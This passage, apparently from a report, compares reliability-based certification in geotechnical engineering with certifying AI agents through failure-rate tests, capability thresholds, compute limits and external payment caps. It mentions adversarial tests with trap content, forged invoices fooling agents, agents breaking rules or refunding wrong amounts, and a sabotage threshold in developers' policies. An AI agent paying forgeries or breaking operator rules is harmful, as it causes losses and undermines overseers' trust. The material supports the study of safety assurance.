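Peck's method does not need probabilities, but Schweckendiek and Korff think the two work well together. An engineer can set the threshold at the measurement for which the estimated probability of failure reaches the permitted limit. In 2017, Spross and Johansson compared the water pressure in a slope's soil after rain with such a threshold to decide whether the slope needed emergency stabilisation. Each new measurement can also update the estimated soil properties, so the probability is based on more evidence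 as the work goes on. This partly addresses Lackner's complaint of 1982, since measuring the structure provides data that the boreholes could not.

### Probability as an option

The second generation of Eurocode 7 also allows designers to verify a foundation by calculating its reliability directly. The target reliability index (β) over 50 years is 3.3, 3.8 or 4.3, depending on the consequences of failure. The code contains few other instructions for this method, so the guideline by van Den Eijnden and colleagues provides more.

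A designer need not treat every quantity as uncertain. For a pile, the ground usually contributes much more uncertainty than the load, and an engineer who knows the ground may have no statistics on the load. Under the guideline, the engineer can assign a standard share of β, 0.8, to the resistance. For a target β of 3.8, this gives 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12%. The engineer then has to show that the pile's resistance is no more likely than that to fall below the value assumed in the design, and can use the ordinary factors for the load.

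The guideline also corrects for the ground not changing from year to year. A 50-year β of 3.8 usually corresponds to an annual β of 4.7, but van Den Eijnden and colleagues recommend an annual value of 4.5 where variable loads have a large influence and 3.9 where they have little.

The guideline neither expects nor intends these calculations to replace the usual factors. Reliability methods take more work and require expertise that many geotechnical engineers lack, so the guideline says it is paramount that experienced specialists carry out or review the analysis. It leaves gross errors to quality control. It also cautions that, excluding gross errors, calculated failure rates tend to exceed observed ones, because designers build in safety that the calculation does not count. For example, they often design the anchors of a retaining wall so that if one fails, the neighbouring anchors can carry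 its load.

The guideline recommends the option mainly for unusual structures, existing structures, and structures with an explicit limit on the probability of failure, such as stores of hazardous substances. An engineer can use an existing structure's past performance to revise the estimate of its strength. Similarly, CSA Group's *Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code* (2025) keeps the resistance and consequence factors for new foundations but offers an optional probabilistic method for evaluating existing bridges. This method uses information about the loads and resistance of the particular bridge.

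## Certifying an AI agent by its failure rate

A geotechnical engineer has to judge a whole site from a few boreholes, but someone certifying an AI agent can measure its failure rate directly by running it on many tasks. This gives a probabilistic criterion that needs no model of load and resistance. It works well for a limit such as one failure in 1,000 tasks. A limit of one in a billion, borrowed from aviation, would require an impractical number of tests, and the methods that avoid running so many mostly rely on assumptions that nobody can test.

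### From test runs to a failure rate

The certifier first defines failure and exposure. For the invoice agent, a failure is a payment to the wrong party, and the unit of exposure is one payment. The certifier then draws invoices at random from the operating domain, runs the agent on them and counts the failures. Finally, the certifier calculates an upper bound on the failure rate and compares it with the limit.

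The bound is easiest to derive when the agent does not fail at all. If it fails on each invoice with probability p, and the trials are independent, it handles n invoices without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure, so statisticians call 3/n the upper bound at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

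| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Under its certificate, the invoice agent must misdirect fewer than one payment in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test invoices with no misdirected payments. At one cent per invoice, the test costs €3,000. Testing for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence would cost €46 million.

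A certifier can also allow a failure or two if the test is longer. With one permitted failure, the test needs about 474,000 invoices. But the certifier has to fix the plan beforehand, because repeating a test makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing a test with no failures. If the vendor repeats that test 20 times without disclosing it, the chance of at least one such result is 64%.

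The test can also reject agents that meet the required failure rate. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has a 22% chance of handling 300,000 invoices without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the tester therefore sets two error rates in advance, one for passing a bad system and one for rejecting a good one, and uses both to calculate the number of test cases.

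### What counts as a trial

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, drawn from the mix of tasks the agent will meet in use. A language model's answers vary between runs, so testers often run the same task many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats every run as an independent trial. This is reasonable for estimating how often one prompt leads to a failure, but repeated runs reveal much less about new tasks. If a certifier runs 3,000 invoices 100 times each, and the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the 300,000 runs amount to only 3,000 independent trials, which support a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses this by tracking uncertainty separately for attempts, tasks and scenarios.

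The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a forgery, and the agent pays 1% of forgeries but makes no mistakes on genuine invoices. Its failure rate is one in 100,000. At a company where forgeries are five times as common, the same agent fails five times as often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same claim about current AI in its title.

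Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this because random tests may rarely include the conditions that account for most of the risk. For agents, it suggests tests with trap content, corrupted memory and faulty tools. A certifier needs only 300 forged invoices to show that the agent pays fewer than 1% of forgeries, but would need a random sample of about 300,000 invoices to get that many forgeries. To convert the result into an overall failure rate, the certifier must also know what share of invoices are forged and test the agent separately on genuine ones.

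A more basic objection is that software failures are systematic, not random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that they come from design flaws, and that measuring them as if they were random does not help to uncover those flaws. An agent that falls for one style of forgery may keep falling for it until somebody changes the agent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that software is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs arrive at random, so its errors do too. Both points can be true, because a failure rate describes an agent together with a stream of tasks but does little to help an engineer find the flaw. Khlaaf also considers risk impossible to assess without a defined operating domain, and the same is true of a failure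 rate.

### One failure in a billion

Civil aviation's best-known safety target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini consider this target sensible because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

It is hard to show that software meets the target. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

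They also checked whether engineers could predict a program's failure rate by extrapolating from earlier bug fixes. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the aviation target after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would have taken 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control, but some AI agents resemble these systems. An agent that handles 50,000 invoices a year makes about six payments an hour, and a certifier can run thousands of copies at once.

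Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one is 50%. To be equally confident about a billion hours, the observer has to see it run for a billion hours without a failure or start with a strong belief in the program. A good development process could give only limited support to such a belief. If a company's last ten products all met the target, the next one has a 92% chance of meeting it by the same reasoning.

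Aviation has the same problem. The target that Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard's conclusion that methods for predicting software reliability from how the software was developed "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, paraphrased the resulting policy as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting some other, insufficient method because nobody can prove that probability. People who cite 10⁻⁹ as a precedent for AI are therefore citing a target, not a rate that anybody measured in software before it flew.

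In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini thought their message still held, though the obstacles had changed. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test itself, including whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can prove. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise found that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

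Littlewood later worked with John Rushby on systems that pair a complex program with one simple enough that it might have no faults. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the simple one at 1%, the pair should fail at most once in a million demands. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this calculation as pure arithmetic. Any auditor could repeat it, but the 1% still depends on the assessor's judgment.

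### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk without quantifying it. They propose certification in two stages. First, a public authority sets the permitted failure probability, δ (delta), and the range of input variation the system must tolerate, ε (epsilon). The developer then runs a statistical test, which outside bodies can repeat with the same δ and ε.

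This division prevents the developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results, and it lets an auditor test a closed model without access to its internals. The developer has to run the test again after an update.

The test does more than count failures. For a system that classifies images, it has five steps.

1. The tester takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, all within ε.
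2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the system assigns to any wrong answer.
3. A standard statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, the tester rescales them and checks again.
4. The tester uses the fitted bell curve to calculate how often a score would cross the threshold for failure.
5. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

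Assuming that scores are normally distributed lets a tester estimate a tiny probability from a small sample. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if the tester made only 100 copies and none scored close to 0.50. That estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail, as the estimates for beams did.

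The margin in the last step then cancels this advantage. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the results, as long as each lies between zero and one. With n photographs, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 1% gives

n = 4.6 / (2t²)

For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, n is about 2 × 10¹⁸. That is 500 million times the 4.6 billion trials of the zero-failure rule, which needs fewer trials because it uses the fact that no failures occurred. Even if a million photographs all had a calculated failure probability of zero, Hoeffding's inequality would only show that the average is below 0.15%. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate n in advance for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and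 could reject systems that are safe enough.

The formal guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normally distributed, which was often the case when testers added random typing errors to a language model's input. The estimates were still close. In one case the method estimated that 94.44% of the changes were harmless, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That is very accurate for an error rate of about 5%, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a rate of 10⁻⁹.

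Levy and Perl offer two fallbacks. One is to check every possible input, which is feasible only in very small cases. The other is to narrow the domain to variations that give normally distributed scores, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The certificate would flag the excluded variations. For the invoice agent, this could mean a certificate that covers synonyms but excludes typing errors, which real invoices contain. The domain would then be chosen to suit the test, when it should reflect the conditions in which the agent will operate. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the certificate would not cover forgery.

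Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. The regulator sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divides it among glare, damaged lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. Levy and Perl call the example a structured proof of concept. It describes a procedure but includes no images, scores or test results. A certifier would have to reconcile the hourly limit with a test that measures a probability per altered image, since a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. The certifier would also have to account for pedestrians whom the system misses in the original photographs, because the test uses only photographs that the system classifies correctly before they are altered.

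### Provable probabilistic safety

Levy and Perl test a system's response to small changes in its inputs. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses whole scenarios, such as a driverless car's trip through a city or a robot's work in a kitchen. It defines residual risk as the total probability of all unsafe scenarios. A system passes if somebody can prove that the residual risk is below a threshold. Developers then improve the system and lower the threshold step by step.

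He and colleagues prefer a probabilistic proof of safety, which tolerates some unsafe scenarios as long as they are rare enough, to a deterministic proof or simulator tests. A deterministic proof would have to show that the system is safe in every possible scenario, which nobody has managed for a car in real traffic. Simulator tests are practical but can underestimate the risk if the simulator differs from the real world. Their example thresholds include 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft.

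The first half of the argument is convincing, since a proof that allows no exceptions is out of reach for any agent that deals with the public. The second half is weaker, because a proof about average risk needs the probability of each scenario, and people have to estimate those probabilities from data, just as they have to build the simulator. If heavy rain is twice as common in a city as estimated, the proof is still mathematically valid but doesn't apply to that city.

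He and colleagues partly deal with this by separating two kinds of variable. Data can describe variables such as weather, which do not respond to the system. For people, who may respond and may even try to defeat the safety measures, they would assume the worst behaviour that is reasonably possible. The same approach would suit forged invoices, because a forger adapts to the agent and last year's forgery rate may be a poor predictor of next year's.

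### Driverless cars

A failure rate can be strong evidence when exposure is large, as it is for driverless cars. By September 2026, the taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver. According to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026), the company calculated that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same distance. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with serious injuries at 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a 95% reduction reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Over 271 million miles, these rates correspond to about three serious crashes instead of 57. Even with a count as small as three, chance could not plausibly account for a gap that large.

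These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

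Even here, defining failure required judgment. Human crashes are recorded in police reports, but Waymo also has to report much smaller incidents. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* therefore used each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. It classified only 22% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable.

The operating domain mattered too. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. This is weak evidence that its cars are safer there, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

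A low death rate is even harder to demonstrate. A car would have to drive 300 million miles without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. Waymo has not driven that far in total. At its present rate of over 4 million miles a week, it would need almost a year and a half to drive 300 million miles, and a certificate for one version of the software would require all those miles to come from that version.

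Most agents do not have this kind of evidence yet. A payment processor that handles five million invoices a year could process enough in a month to check a failure limit of one in 100,000. But a company may not discover a misdirected payment until the real supplier complains, whereas drivers notice a crash at once.

### How reliable agents are now

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as issuing refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

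They measured reliability separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

Across models released over 24 months, success rates rose substantially but reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and a barely visible one on the general tasks. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, and many were sensitive to changes in wording. Recent models were much better at estimating their overall accuracy, but not consistently better at identifying which answers were wrong. The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a problem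 for certifying invoice agents.

These measurements are useful for comparing agents but cannot show that an agent meets a strict limit on its failure rate. A perfect score on all 26 airline tasks would show only, at 95% confidence, that an agent fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks. The test also illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's worry about how answers are marked. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also used a language model to judge rule violations, and they acknowledge that its judgments may be unreliable.

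METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. It calculates one length for a 50% chance of success and a shorter one for 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the length was about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but a certifier needs to know how quickly the length shrinks as the required success rate rises. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives 36 seconds for 99% success and less than a twentieth of a second for one failure in 100,000, which is too short to be a task. A certifier cannot learn much about rare failures from a curve fitted to success rates in the middle of the range.

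### Why copies fail together

Suppose 1,000 companies each pay 50,000 invoices a year, and one payment in 100,000 goes to the wrong recipient. The expected total is 500 misdirected payments a year, whether the companies use human clerks or copies of one agent. Different clerks make different mistakes, but copies of an agent run on the same model, so a forger who finds an invoice that fools one copy can send it to all 1,000 companies on the same day. The average failure rate does not distinguish errors spread over the year from errors concentrated in a single day.

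A second copy of an agent is also a poor check on the first. If two agents each fail once in 100,000 invoices and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same invoice once in 10 billion. If they always fail on the same invoices, both will fail once in 100,000, which is no better than one agent alone.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that separate teams had written to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together even if the teams made different mistakes. Suppose 1% of invoices are tricky, and each of two agents fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each agent then has a failure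 rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates predicts one joint failure in a million invoices, but if the agents fail independently among the tricky invoices, they will both fail on one invoice in 10,000.

Using different models gives limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as agents improve. Results on exam questions may not carry over to invoices, but a certifier could measure how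 often two agents fail together on the actual task. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, however, demonstrating that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion takes as many trials as demonstrating it for a single agent.

### Disasters too rare to sample

To estimate the chance that an agent helps to shut down a power grid, risk modellers divide the disaster into steps. They cannot wait for it to happen several times and measure how often it does. For a cyberattack, the steps might be that a criminal group attempts it, the agent gives useful help, the attack gets past the defences and it causes serious damage. Experts estimate the probability of each step and a range around it, and a computer combines the estimates. The non-profit SaferAI has built such models for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

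Multiplying the probabilities of a model's steps also compounds their uncertainty. If a model has five steps and the experts' range for each spans a factor of ten, the range for the result spans a factor of about 170 when the errors are independent. It can span a factor of 100,000 if the experts err in the same direction on every step.

Experts also disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. The gap remained after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. If a regulator had set a limit of 1%, the verdict would have depended on which group it asked.

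Asking several language models would not produce a useful panel either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the usual figure among people is 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

Like the notional failure probabilities of structural codes, such estimates are useful mainly for comparison. If a new safeguard halves the chance that an attack gets past the defences, it halves the estimated risk, whichever group of experts supplied the other numbers. A developer can therefore use such estimates to choose between safeguards, but a certifier who has to decide whether the risk is below a fixed limit needs the absolute number, which here is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

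## Certifying an AI agent by fixed limits and margins

A certifier who cannot estimate how often an agent will fail can still check other things against fixed limits. Developers and regulators have set limits on what an AI model can do and on the computation used to train it. Companies can restrict what an agent can access, and makers of aircraft software have long had to follow stricter procedures where a failure would be worse. All of these criteria are deterministic, so they raise the same questions as a safety factor about whether any evidence supports the size of the margin and which uncertainty it covers.

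### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers' policies outline such thresholds and rely on model evaluations, which test what a model can do, to determine whether a model has crossed them.

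The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the developer adds safeguards.

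These thresholds apply to a model, not to an agent in its operating domain, and they cover only catastrophes, so a model far below all of them could still pay forged invoices.

The response to a crossed threshold has also become less fixed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic would still delay in some cases, for example if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Building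 codes avoid this problem because they bind every designer in a jurisdiction.

### Buffers before the threshold

Models improve between tests, and a test can miss an ability that a skilled user would find. Developers therefore try to act before a model reaches the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A warning test was supposed to trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The October 2024 version dropped the number. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities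 were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a condition that gave outsiders no number to check.

Google DeepMind linked its buffer to time in version 2.0 of its framework. An alert threshold flagged that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If the critical level corresponds to a test score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months, the alert has to be at 65 or lower. If scores rise twice as fast, the company has to lower the alert to 50 or test twice as often. Anyone with the scores could check the size of this buffer, which covers the known uncertainty about growth between tests but not the chance that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60.

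Version 2.0 is no longer in force. Google DeepMind (2025) still promises to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 the company added a second set of levels, Tracked Capability Levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

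OpenAI has used uncertainty as a safety margin. In August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, less precise tests trigger the response earlier. A developer therefore benefits from better testing, much as a designer benefits from investigating the site under the Canadian bridge code. But the Canadian code publishes a factor for each level of understanding, while OpenAI's announcement does not specify how much doubt is enough to trigger the response.

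### The safety margin in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a provider normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then applies a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

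The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. Capabilities may improve after the assessment, tests may fail to bring out everything the model can do, and people may get around the safeguards. These resemble uncertainties in structural engineering. Growing capability is like an uncertain load, fallible safeguards are like an uncertain resistance, and weak tests are like model error. The American load and resistance factors had a value for each such uncertainty, but the European code gives none. It requires only an "appropriate" margin and lets providers express the risk in a word such as "moderate". Two providers could follow the code with very different margins, and a regulator would struggle to tell which was larger.

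The code does create a way to calibrate the margin later. Providers have to estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and report the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. Under the code, the margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If regulators compared several years of estimates with what happened, they could learn how large the margin needs to be.

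### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains a number but has still been hard to apply. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if normal progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

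Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 10%, it would pass a limit of two with no margin, despite a 44% chance that the true factor was above two.

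On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner notes that, according to a document on the company's newest model dated the day before, that model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document describes a single model and the filing describes the direction of the company's research.

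There is a good case for counting expectations, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. A foundation engineer who waits for the wall to crack before adding props makes the same mistake. But a forecast is harder to audit than a measurement. The later filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because METR could not publish it.

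Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a constant or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement. That distinction is reasonable and the company publishes its changes, but a steel designer cannot change the safety factor four months before checking a beam.

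The measurements are also becoming less certain. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant capabilities of public models are becoming harder to measure. So the uncertainty grows as models approach the limit, and a margin of fixed size covers a shrinking share of it.

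### How an uncalibrated margin can buy time

The old safety factor of 5/3 for steel was also a judgment, but decades of standing buildings supported it. AI developers' buffers have no such record. A defender can reply that a buffer can be useful without being accurate, because it is meant to make developers start work on safeguards early. A buffer that is too wide makes the developer do necessary work sooner than it had to, but without any buffer a model may become dangerous before the safeguards exist.

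The argument also suggests sizing a buffer by comparing the time it provides with the time the safeguards take to build. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At the doubled pace, it lasts about five. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a sixfold buffer could run out between two of them, although the policy requires extra analyses for markedly more capable models. The time is useful only if somebody has to act in it, so a buffer gives warning but does not guarantee protection under a policy with no fixed response to a threshold.

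### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives

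6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

The model is just below the limit, and with 17 trillion fragments it would be just above. An auditor with the training records can repeat this calculation in a minute without running the model. Exceeding the limit only creates a legal presumption that brings extra duties, so staying below it does not mean the model is safe.

The 10²⁵ threshold has little to do with harm. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they accept that the threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They say the threshold was useful because it singled out the most advanced models, and that it loses this use as computing gets cheaper.

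Better algorithms cause the opposite error. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed limit would then cover many ordinary large models and miss a small dangerous one. The drafters suggest updating the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the small dangerous ones.

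Training compute is an even poorer guide to agents, because the same model can summarise invoices in one agent and hold the bank password in another. The European code accounts for this by requiring risk assessments to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs.

### Limits enforced outside the agent

A company can rule out some failures by controlling what the agent has access to. For example, it can place a payment gateway between the invoice agent and the bank. The gateway is an ordinary program that holds the bank password and pays or refuses each request based on the amount, the recipient and the total already paid that day.

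An agent that pays 50,000 invoices a year pays about 200 each working day. If they average €400, it normally sends €80,000 a day. Under the rule that an accountant approves anything above €5,000, the agent could still make 200 false payments of €5,000 in a day, a total of €1 million. A daily cap of €100,000 cuts the largest possible daily loss to a tenth of that and still lets the agent pay 25% more than on a normal day.

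The company can calibrate this margin from its payment records, which show how often legitimate payments exceed €100,000 in a day, and its accounts, which show what loss it could survive. Because neither figure depends on the agent's failure rate, the cap is more robust than any capability threshold or failure-rate test. It limits the loss even if the certifier has badly underestimated that rate or a forger has taken complete control of the agent.

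But the cap only limits the loss per day, so if the accountant reconciles the books once a week, a forger can take €500,000 over five working days. The forger can also avoid the accountant by splitting a false invoice for €20,000 into five for €4,000. If one forgery fools the agents of 1,000 companies at once, the companies could lose a total of €100 million in a day without any of them exceeding its cap. The cap also delays genuine payments when €120,000 of invoices arrive at the end of a quarter, and staff who often see such delays will be tempted to raise the cap.

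Narrow permissions reduce the loss further. The gateway can refuse any account not on a list of approved suppliers, provided the agent cannot edit the list. In its policy, Anthropic recommends similar restrictions inside AI companies and expects developers to combine them with code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can show that a program obeys a rule for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. Suppose the gateway has a daily limit L and keeps a running total S that starts each day at zero. When the agent requests a payment of x, the gateway pays only if x is positive and S + x is at most L, and then it adds x to S.

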